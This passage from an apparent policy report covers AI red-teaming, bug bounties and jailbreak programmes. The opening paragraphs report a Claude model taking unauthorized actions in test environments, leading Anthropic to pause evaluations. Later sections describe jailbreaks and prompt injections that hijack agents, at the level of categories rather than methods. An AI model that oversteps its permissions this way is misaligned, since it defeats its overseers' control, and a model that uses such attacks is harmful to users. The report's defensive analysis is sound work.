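The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office that cites the company's own account. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, then halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also briefly stopped its in-house evaluations. The external pause, which Reuters put at "several weeks", kept even testers with lasting access from doing this work. By 31 August Anthropic had added safeguards and resumed the external tests.

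Long-running tests therefore need repeated checks on the test environment as well as on the model. Before each run, someone should confirm that the agent can't reach outside systems and holds no working passwords for them. Someone with the authority to stop the agent also needs to watch what it does, because a log that nobody reads for three months can't prevent harm during that time. The retailer has an easier job, but should still make sure its test chatbot can't send real money.

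A set-up may fail to contain a newer model even if it contained the previous one. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a misconfigured task with no permitted solution, to see whether it stays within bounds.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements apply either way.

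Before release, the code mainly calls for a periodic check. Evaluators should have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Few of the disclosed testing periods were that long. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone qualified after a proper search.

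The code requires developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to run lighter evaluations at set points during its life. For their most capable models, they normally have to update their risk report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A similar exemption from this access requirement applies to models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

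Under the code's safe harbour, a developer may not take legal action against these evaluators over their testing or publication if they meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. The developer also normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms make ongoing outside testing possible, but don't guarantee that anyone will do it.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts its embedded assessors towards that pledge. OpenAI has also called for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

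Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

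Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but a year is a long time between checks when models change so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. If an auditor had visited every January, Opus 4.6 would have been in use for 11 months before the next visit. The auditor could then have examined records of any tests run in the meantime, but a flaw those tests missed could already have caused harm.

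## Standing bug bounty and disclosure programmes for AI flaws

A standing programme gives customers, hobbyists and professional researchers somewhere to report flaws they find at any time, whereas auditors and hired red teams look for flaws at times the owner has chosen. AI developers have taken most of their procedures from conventional software security but have had to write new rules about which flaws count. The public programmes of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft generally don't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the most serious ones through private programmes with much stricter secrecy.

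### From report to payment

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' AI models. Its terms, updated in October 2026, set a time limit for most steps. A researcher can first send a short summary that names the model and the kind of flaw. 0DIN replies within three business days, saying whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. The researcher then decides whether to send the full details, which 0DIN tries to confirm within two weeks. Once the two sides agree a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days and tries to contact the company whose model has the flaw.

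If each step took the full time allowed, the researcher would be paid about seven weeks after the first message, plus the time needed to write the report and agree the contract. The early summary keeps the researcher from giving away weeks of work on a flaw that 0DIN won't pay for, and saves 0DIN from checking long reports that are out of scope.

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* describes a more traditional process, in which the researcher submits everything at the start. Microsoft's engineers check the report, but the company doesn't promise to finish by any date. It may pay the researcher before it has fixed the flaw, so customers may still be at risk after the payment. A researcher who thinks Microsoft has misjudged the severity or the reward can ask for one further review within 30 days.

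The two programmes also treat duplicates differently. Microsoft pays for the first eligible report, and for a later one only if it contains new information. 0DIN splits the reward when several people report the same flaw within seven days, provided the severity is medium or higher. Two equally good reports of a $5,000 flaw, sent three days apart, would therefore earn $2,500 each. This reduces the risk that researchers go unpaid because someone else reported the flaw slightly earlier. For low-severity flaws, 0DIN pays the first reporter in full, the second 50% and the third 20%. Three people working together could therefore earn 170% of the reward by reporting a low-severity flaw separately, compared with 100% for a joint report.

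In conventional software, a confirmed flaw may also get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public list that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to some flaws in its software, but not to jailbreaks or other problems with a model's behaviour. The retailer from earlier examples could therefore use the list to look up known flaws in its web server, but not known jailbreaks of the model behind its refund chatbot.

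### Why AI flaws fit badly

Google began rewarding reports about its generative AI products in October 2023. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts over 140 reports in the first year, about one in six of which led a product team to reduce the problem. That rate was similar to the rate in Google's other bounty programmes, but the AI reports were unusually hard to check. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even from a clear report with a video of the chatbot misbehaving. They couldn't tell whether they or the reporter had made a mistake, or whether the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred attempts.

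By the rule of three, staff would need about 300 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a flaw that rare even once. They would also need to use the right version of the model. Google found that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that a flaw can disappear and come back as developers adjust a model.

Better records help with some of this. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks researchers to include the ID of the conversation in which the flaw appeared. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Developers consulted for the paper said they also need the model's version, the reporter's location and how they accessed the model. Someone can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and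 the same input may not work in all three.

The severity of AI flaws is also hard to judge. The owner of a breached customer database can count the exposed records, but there is no such count for a chatbot's harmful answer. Google's staff also found it hard to say how much harm a particular jailbreak did to users, because jailbreaks usually affect only the session of the person who carries them out.

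A single jailbreak may also work on models from several companies, and the researcher then has to report it to each of them, usually on different forms. Longpre and colleagues describe AI researchers who asked them where to report such flaws, and often there were several places. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so if a researcher tells only one company, the others may remain exposed.

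Partial fixes are a problem for any programme that pays the first person to report a flaw. Google warns that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks. Suppose a developer pays for one, trains the model against it, and cuts its success rate from 80% to 20%. Someone else then submits a reworded version that works 60% of the time. If the developer pays again, it could go on paying for rewordings indefinitely, but if it refuses, nobody outside the company has a financial reason to test the fix.

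Microsoft normally refuses rewards for types of flaw that it is already working to reduce broadly. This rule saves money, but outsiders can't easily know which types these are. A researcher could spend a month on an attack and learn only afterwards that it was excluded.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that can cause real harm even if they aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers three areas:

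- **Agents.** The main concern is prompt injection by a third party that makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The programme also accepts cases in which an agent carries out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or causes some other plausible and material harm.
- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** This includes model outputs that reveal confidential information related to the model's reasoning.
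- **Accounts and the platform.** Examples include getting round controls on automated use or evading a ban.

A prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time. This gives researchers a clear target and saves staff from chasing attacks they may never see succeed. But a measured rate depends partly on luck. If staff try each attack ten times and require five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% will fail the check about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts and the same 50% threshold, the weaker attack would pass only about 3% of the time, but the stronger one would still fail nearly half the time.

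The threshold also measures how reliably an attack works, not how much harm it does. An attack that works 10% of the time falls well short of 50%, but if 10,000 people's agents read a web page containing it, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 as an email assistant, only one of its three automated attackers would have met OpenAI's standard, but most companies would also want to know about the one that succeeded 41% of the time. A company that copies the rule could pay a smaller reward for less reliable attacks with serious consequences.

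OpenAI's programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for more dangerous content. It can make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if it could take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition favours flaws that can be fixed outright over those that a developer can only make less frequent by retraining the model.

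OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty runs alongside its older Security Bug Bounty, and their teams can reroute reports to each other. Flaws that let someone use features or data without permission belong in the security programme. A single report could involve both safety and security issues, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did. Because reports can be rerouted, researchers don't need to know how OpenAI divides the work, and a report sent to the wrong team isn't simply rejected.

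The choice of programme can affect the reward, however. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary of press coverage, the safety programme paid up to $7,500 at launch for severe flaws that researchers could reproduce consistently. DIGIT gave the security programme's maximum as $100,000. The security programme is also older, and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Both use the Bugcrowd platform and, as Kovacs reported, largely the same rules.

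### What Google, Microsoft and 0DIN pay for

Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme in October 2025. The amount depends on both the flaw and the product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products, such as the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in standard ones. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. Outstanding reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

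SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, like jailbreaks, are out of scope for Google's bug bounty programme. But Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* quotes an eligible example in which an indirect prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. Google probably pays for an attack's consequence, regardless of the technique, so using hidden text to unlock someone's front door could earn thousands of dollars, while using it to make Gemini say something strange would earn nothing.

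Google wants people to report harmful content through the feedback function in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, argue that this function records the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to address the reproducibility problem. But the function offers no reward, so it's more likely to collect problems users find by accident than attacks that took a skilled person weeks to develop. In late 2024 Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, which would support some of that skilled work.

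Microsoft pays between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant. The highest rewards are for conventional weaknesses, such as one that lets an attacker run their own code. The two categories that concern inference, the process by which a model produces an answer, pay no more than $8,000. A report that Microsoft considers incomplete earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft normally excludes harmful content, prompt injection that affects only the attacker, and flaws in OpenAI's models, which researchers should report to OpenAI.

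0DIN pays for ordinary jailbreaks, but not much. Its *Program Scope* listed rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting a model to produce restricted content, and $15,000 for extracting a closed model's weights. In mid-2026 it covered 41 models and products from 14 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It excluded jailbreaks on some topics for particular models, such as illegal drugs for Claude.

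| Programme | Main flaws that earn a reward | Main exclusions | Usual range or maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; prompt injections that work less than half the time | $7,500 at launch |
| Google AI programme | Attacks that change a victim's account, steal data or extract a model's parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |
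| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws that affect customers | Content problems; prompt injections that affect only the attacker | $100 to $30,000 |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks, extraction of weights, harmful actions through AI applications | Certain topics on certain models | $500 to $15,000 |

The first three programmes pay mainly for attacks that harm somebody other than the attacker or expose the company's own secrets. The retailer shouldn't copy them too closely, because a customer who talks the refund chatbot into an improper payment takes money from the retailer without harming other customers or leaking data. Under a rule like Microsoft's, reporting the flaw that worries the retailer most might earn nothing. The retailer could instead reward any improper refund above £50 that a tester obtains from a test copy of the chatbot in at least three of ten attempts.

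Google and Microsoft also run campaigns for invited researchers. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an AI event in Tokyo that produced over 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year of Google's AI rewards. The Tokyo researchers were invited, and Google may have set different rewards, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the event format. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a month-long bounty of up to $30,000 that was open only to participants in its live hacking event.

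The public programmes also have to handle large numbers of submissions. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme in October 2026 because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google told researchers to use its other programmes instead.

### How jailbreak challenges became standing programmes

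Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its public models. In August 2024, it announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that it was also inviting researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. This expansion led to the two-month test of Constitutional Classifiers.

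Anthropic started with a small group so that it could refine its procedures and give participants quick, useful feedback, and it planned to open the programme more widely later. Quick feedback is valuable because a tester who waits a week to hear whether an answer counted can try very few ideas in a two-month test.

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another challenge with an updated version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top reward rose to $25,000, and people from the earlier programme took part alongside new applicants. The challenge ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, which would also test other safety systems as the company developed them. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums.

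The move kept together a group that already knew the rules and had practised against earlier classifiers, so Anthropic didn't need to recruit and train a new group for each model. Accepting new applications reduces the risk that such a group runs out of ideas.

By March 2026 Anthropic described the programme as ongoing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) aims to find universal jailbreaks in live systems, assess the safeguards continuously, test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks, and give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already in circulation. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants get free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic also runs occasional campaigns on classifiers it hopes to release.

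The free model removes an obstacle for independent researchers, who would otherwise have to pay for thousands of attempts. It also lets them attack current safeguards rather than a copy from months earlier. But the programme's scope is narrower than it was in 2024. Anthropic now mainly wants jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats, and it gives accepted participants a set of test questions. Someone with a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would have to report it elsewhere.

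About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) similarly offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. Testing began on 16 September 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize the following spring, but for five biological questions, and only for GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

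What "universal" means depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an acceptable answer to each question, independently of the others. It would get acceptable answers to all five questions about 33% of the time, but to all ten only about 11% of the time. So a win against GPT-5.5 wouldn't prove that its safeguards were weaker than GPT-5's, even if nobody had won the earlier challenge.

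On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 challenge into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. People already attacking GPT-5.5 could win the higher reward until testing on that model ended on 27 July. OpenAI said the programme was part of its work to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable in biology. NDTV reported that the company wanted to find and fix flaws continuously, before anyone could exploit them.

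| Programme | Target | Top reward | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | $15,000 | Limited test |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | 18 May 2025 |
| Anthropic, as of March 2026 | Safeguards on its live models | $35,000 | None |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | Limited to one model |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July | 27 July 2026 |
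| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | $50,000 | None |

A standing programme should get flaws in new models reported sooner. Under the 2025 rules, a jailbreak that worked only on GPT-5's successor would not have qualified for the prize. The permanent programme covers new models as OpenAI adds them, and its members don't have to reapply.

A prize for the first universal jailbreak encourages people to start quickly, but those who believe someone else has already won may stop. Non-disclosure agreements make this worse because competitors can't tell each other how far they have got. Under its current terms, Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so participants have a reason to continue after someone else succeeds. In its July announcement, OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak but doesn't say whether only the first qualifies.

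Rewards probably have to rise as safeguards improve. Anthropic's production classifiers withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. If a participant had found one in the next hour, a $35,000 reward would have averaged about $20 per hour across all participants' work. Skilled security researchers can earn more than that elsewhere, so some need another reason to take part, such as curiosity or smaller payments for partial success.

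Anthropic has reported attempts, estimated hours and findings from several of its bounty tests, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement of the permanent programme whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had beaten its safeguards, or because successful attacks made it want more testing. Outsiders would need the number of active participants, their hours and their best partial results to judge which is more likely.

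### Secrecy and safe harbour

The private jailbreak programmes require much more secrecy than ordinary bounties. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5 challenge covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, and OpenAI used the same terms for GPT-5.5.

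In ordinary bounties, secrecy usually ends some time after a fix. Microsoft lets researchers describe their work in general terms once it has fixed the flaw, and asks them to keep details that would help attackers private for another 30 days. A researcher who tries to impose a deadline for the fix loses the reward. 0DIN gives the company behind an AI application up to 120 days before publishing. Google requires time to fix a flaw before researchers disclose it, but doesn't otherwise try to control what they publish.

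These rules assume that a flaw is fixed on a particular date. A jailbreak that a developer has only made less reliable may never become clearly safe to publish. 0DIN therefore treats model flaws differently from application flaws. It sets no fixed deadline for publishing a model flaw, and waits until it decides that the flaw no longer has a material effect on mainstream models. This protects users of models from companies that are slower to fix flaws, but it could keep a finding private for years.

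The case for secrecy is strongest for biological risks. Someone else could use a working universal jailbreak, and it may still work on other companies' models after one developer has blocked it. A malicious user could learn from the test questions which information developers consider most dangerous. Feedback on failed attempts would help attackers as well as testers. OpenAI therefore invites people from a vetted list of trusted biological red teamers and reviews other applications. Anthropic gives little explanation in its programme terms of why the agreement needs to be so broad, beyond protecting the programme's confidentiality.

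A ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to justify than a ban on sharing live ones. It prevents outside researchers from checking whether a fix worked or learning from the method. It can also stop participants from warning other developers. If a participant in Anthropic's programme finds a jailbreak and suspects that it also works on OpenAI's models, the terms appear to require Anthropic's permission before they can tell OpenAI. Anthropic could solve this by agreeing in advance that testers may report such flaws privately to other affected developers.

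Longpre and colleagues want reporting to be more open than this. They include academics and staff from Google, Hugging Face and the CERT security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They consulted 49 experts, including two each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about those two companies' reporting channels or weren't sure which flaws belonged in them. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion contributes to a culture of posting jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, nine allowed public disclosure, eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports.

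They also call safe harbour for good-faith researchers essential. Someone testing a safeguard against biological misuse can look like an attacker to a monitoring system. Without safe harbour, the tester could lose an account they need for work, or worry about legal action. The safe harbour in the EU's code of practice covers only independent evaluators who meet its conditions, which excludes many people who find flaws.

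Developers can offer legal protection without offering money. In July 2024 OpenAI didn't pay for most flaws in its models' behaviour, but its bounty rules extended safe harbour to research on those flaws if it followed the policy. Google's usage policy makes exceptions for scientific and educational work, and Google says this allows researchers to report flaws through its feedback buttons. These promises cost much less than a bounty. However, protecting everybody who claims to be testing biological safeguards would give attackers an excuse. A developer could reasonably protect anyone who reports promptly and doesn't share dangerous outputs, while limiting the most sensitive tests to people it has vetted.

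Some evidence is unsafe to collect or send. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, possessing the output may be illegal even for someone who wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in that case. Developers should tell people to report it to the proper authorities without saving or attaching the material.

To reduce the paperwork, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't process the report. For other flaws, it produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. The reporter can just download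 the file or send it to several developers, security bodies and public databases at once.

Sending one report to every company concerned would help with a jailbreak that affects many models. It wouldn't override a non-disclosure agreement, and sending a dangerous jailbreak to more recipients makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of a leak by not storing reports centrally. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws and helped to improve it. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination between developers.

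## How long flaws stay open under each schedule, and at what cost

A better reporting form may save a few days, but exposure time also includes the time before anyone finds the flaw and the time the owner needs to fix it. The testing schedule mainly affects how soon someone finds a flaw. A simple model gives a rough estimate of this effect for flaws that appear after launch, for instance because the retailer has edited its chatbot's system prompt.

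### A model of exposure time

Suppose the retailer hires a red team every T days, each engagement catches a given flaw with probability p, and a fix takes F days. The flaw can appear on any day between two engagements, so the next one is T/2 days away on average. Each time an engagement misses the flaw, customers are exposed for another T days. Something that works with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so there are 1/p − 1 misses on average before the engagement that catches it. Adding the parts gives

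mean exposure = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + F = T(1/p − 1/2) + F

For continuous testing, let h be the chance that testers find the flaw on any given day while it is still open. If h is 0.02, they have one chance in 50 each day and need 50 days on average. The formula is

mean exposure = 1/h + F

An independent bounty programme adds its own daily rate to h, as long as both rates are small.

The model assumes that flaws appear at times unrelated to the schedule and that missing a flaw in one engagement doesn't make missing it in another more likely. It also assumes that h stays the same however long the flaw has been open, and that a fix takes equally long under every schedule and removes the flaw completely.

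The numbers in this example are illustrative. Engagements happen every 182 days and catch 80% of flaws, continuous testing finds flaws at a rate of 0.02 a day, and a bounty adds 0.01 a day.

| Schedule | Mean exposure if a fix takes 14 days | Mean exposure if a fix takes 60 days | Flaws not found within 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly engagements | About 150 days | About 196 days | 20% |
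| Half-yearly engagements and a bounty | 76 days | 122 days | 3% |
| Continuous testing | 64 days | 110 days | 3% |
| Continuous testing and a bounty | 47 days | 93 days | Less than 1% |

The second row is calculated by multiplying, for each day, the chance that the engagements haven't yet found the flaw by the chance that the bounty hasn't, then adding up the results for all days. The bounty shortens the time a flaw stays open by about 75 days for a company that relies on half-yearly engagements, but by only 17 for one that already tests continuously.

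Better engagements alone wouldn't match continuous testing. Even if every engagement caught every flaw, mean exposure would still be 105 days, because the testers would arrive three months, on average, after a flaw appeared. If each engagement caught 80% of flaws, the retailer would need one about every 67 days to match continuous testing.

Continuous testing leaves flaws open longer than half-yearly engagements do if h is below about 0.0073 a day. At that rate, 1/h equals 182 × 0.75, or 136.5 days, and the two schedules break even. The repair time F is the same under both, so it doesn't affect the break-even rate.

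Continuous testing saves about 86 days compared with fixed-term engagements whether a fix takes 14 days or 60, but that is 57% of the total with a 14-day fix and 44% with a 60-day fix. A retailer that tests continuously and takes 60 days to fix a flaw would gain 46 days by cutting that to 14, nearly three times what it would gain from the bounty.

### What the model leaves out

A test before release can remove flaws before any customer is exposed to them. Suppose a planned release contains ten new flaws. If continuous testing starts at launch, each flaw stays open for 64 days on average, a total of 640 flaw-days. An engagement just before launch would catch eight of the ten. If the next engagements follow at 182-day intervals, the other two flaws stay open for about 241 days each, or roughly 480 flaw-days in total, so in this case the engagements do better than continuous testing. A pre-release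 engagement followed by continuous testing would reduce the total to 128 flaw-days.

This favours tying engagements to releases, as HackerOne does for its own products. But the retailer can only schedule engagements around changes it knows about. If its supplier replaces the underlying model without notice, the retailer has no pre-release version to test.

Some flaws can be found only through concentrated effort, and an average discovery rate can hide how long they take to find. Suppose continuous testing finds half the flaws at a rate of 0.039 a day and the other half at 0.001. The average rate is still 0.02, but the mean time to find a flaw is about 513 days, instead of the 50 it would be if every flaw were found at the average rate, because each hard flaw takes 1,000 days on average. If a half-yearly engagement catches all the easy flaws and 60% of the hard ones, it catches 80% overall,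 and the mean time to find a flaw is about 152 days. Universal jailbreaks may be like the hard flaws, since the people who cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's public demo did so only on its sixth and seventh days.

Testers who share methods also tend to miss the same flaws. The formula for engagements gives every flaw an independent 80% chance of discovery each time. But a team that returns with the same techniques may find 80% of flaws on its first visit and never find the rest, which would stay open until someone else found them or the team changed its approach. An automated tool that replays one list of attacks every night has the same problem. These shared blind spots make an independent bounty or a new team more valuable than the model suggests.

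### Evidence from web browsers

Browsers provide some of the best data for checking these assumptions. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 security reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 about Firefox.

Repairs often took longer than the 60 days in the example. In stable releases, the versions most people use, the mean time from the first report to a fix was 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox. A minority of slow repairs probably raised these averages a lot, since developers fixed most flaws quickly and a fifth of them within five days.

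To see whether the discovery rate is constant, Atefi and colleagues measured how often a second person independently reported a known but unfixed flaw. The probability was highest in the first few days, then fell steeply and levelled off, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number can stay hidden for a long time. A constant h is therefore a reasonable approximation for flaws that survive the first few days, but it is too low for the easy ones.

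The rate was far lower than in the example. About 9% of flaws in the stable releases had a second discoverer. Dividing that by the mean repair time gives a very rough rate of 0.001 a day for each flaw, a twentieth of the illustrative 0.02. The slow repairs make this estimate too low, but even five times that rate would fall short of the break-even point. An engagement of a few weeks probably wouldn't catch 80% of such flaws either. An owner needs its own estimates of p and h before relying on the model, and can get them by planting known flaws and timing how long testers take to find them.

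The browser data also support using outsiders alongside staff. Atefi and colleagues found that the two groups reported significantly different types of flaws. In Chromium, for example, staff most often reported failures to stay within the limits of a memory buffer, while outsiders most often reported the use of pointers to memory the program had already released. A bounty may therefore greatly increase the discovery rate for some types of flaws and hardly change it for others.

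### What ordinary bounties cost and find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the classic comparison between bounties and hired staff, also uses browser data. It found that over three years Chrome's programme paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. The programmes accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

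Finifter and colleagues concluded that the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes compared favourably with hiring full-time security researchers. According to Network Computing, they put the average daily cost at $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against about $500 for one developer on a browser security team, including overheads. One employee would have been unlikely to find as many flaws. But the comparison understates the cost of bounties, because it counts the full cost of an employee but only the rewards for bounties, not the staff who check the reports.

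Bounties can be this cheap because the owner pays only for successful searches, leaving hunters unpaid for those that find nothing. Most people who received a reward from either programme received just one, and hunting for bugs usually paid less than a full-time job.

Walshe and Simpson later covered a wider range of companies in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, using data collected on 212 HackerOne programmes around the start of 2019. The average programme cost $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year, which was more than the cost of hiring one extra software engineer in London but less than that of hiring two. It could expect 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical, at about $540 per valid report. Costs varied widely, and PayPal's new programme was costing $3,766 a day because people were finding many critical flaws.

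Bug bounty programmes usually receive fewer reports as they age. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 HackerOne programmes and found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and 16% as many in its hundredth.

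Walshe and Simpson describe the rate as relatively constant after the initial period, which is compatible with Maillart's finding. Under Maillart's formula, the weekly rate falls by only about a quarter between the end of the first year and the end of the second, which would look almost flat on a chart of a programme's whole life. There are exceptions, such as Twitter, whose rate barely fell.

Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Rewards tended to rise for later discoveries, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the expected payoff from looking for a tenth flaw in the same programme was only about a third of that for the first. Researchers did better by switching to another programme, and many did so. Existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month, on average, for each new programme that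 opened that month.

A bounty can find fewer flaws even if the product is no safer. If hunters' attention fell to 40% of its original level, the bounty in the example would add 0.004 a day instead of 0.01, and mean exposure with continuous testing and the bounty would rise from 47 days to about 56. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new people and drawing attention to major updates, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards.

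### Whether higher rewards help

Across the programmes that Walshe and Simpson studied, the average bounty was almost unrelated to the number of reports. But companies with well-protected products may have to offer more to attract anyone, so comparing companies can't show what would happen if one of them raised its rewards.

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google employees, compared reports from before and after the change. The total number of reports rose by about 37%, but they found no firm evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. The evidence of an effect was stronger for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same had no similar rise in valuable reports.

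The number of high- or critical-severity flaws reported to Google rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average reward for them rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly spending on these rewards therefore grew by about $93,000. Even if the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, each extra flaw cost Google about $17,000, because it was also paying more for flaws that people would have reported anyway.

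After Google raised its rewards, the number of new researchers hardly changed, but the newcomers included a few who were very productive, and existing participants turned to more valuable targets. A company that raises its rewards should therefore judge the results by the severity of the flaws rather than by how many people join.

### What carries over to AI

Paying only for success works the same way for AI flaws, and competition for researchers probably does too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mozilla's 0DIN all want people who are good at jailbreaking models. If one of them opens a new challenge, the others may receive fewer reports even though their safeguards haven't changed. Even fewer people have the training to test models on biological weapons, and higher rewards can't quickly increase their number.

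Frequent model releases could slow the decline in reports. Each release can introduce new flaws, so a researcher who has run out of ideas on one model has a reason to try the next. Maillart and colleagues suggest promoting major updates, and a campaign for each new model is an obvious way to do that.

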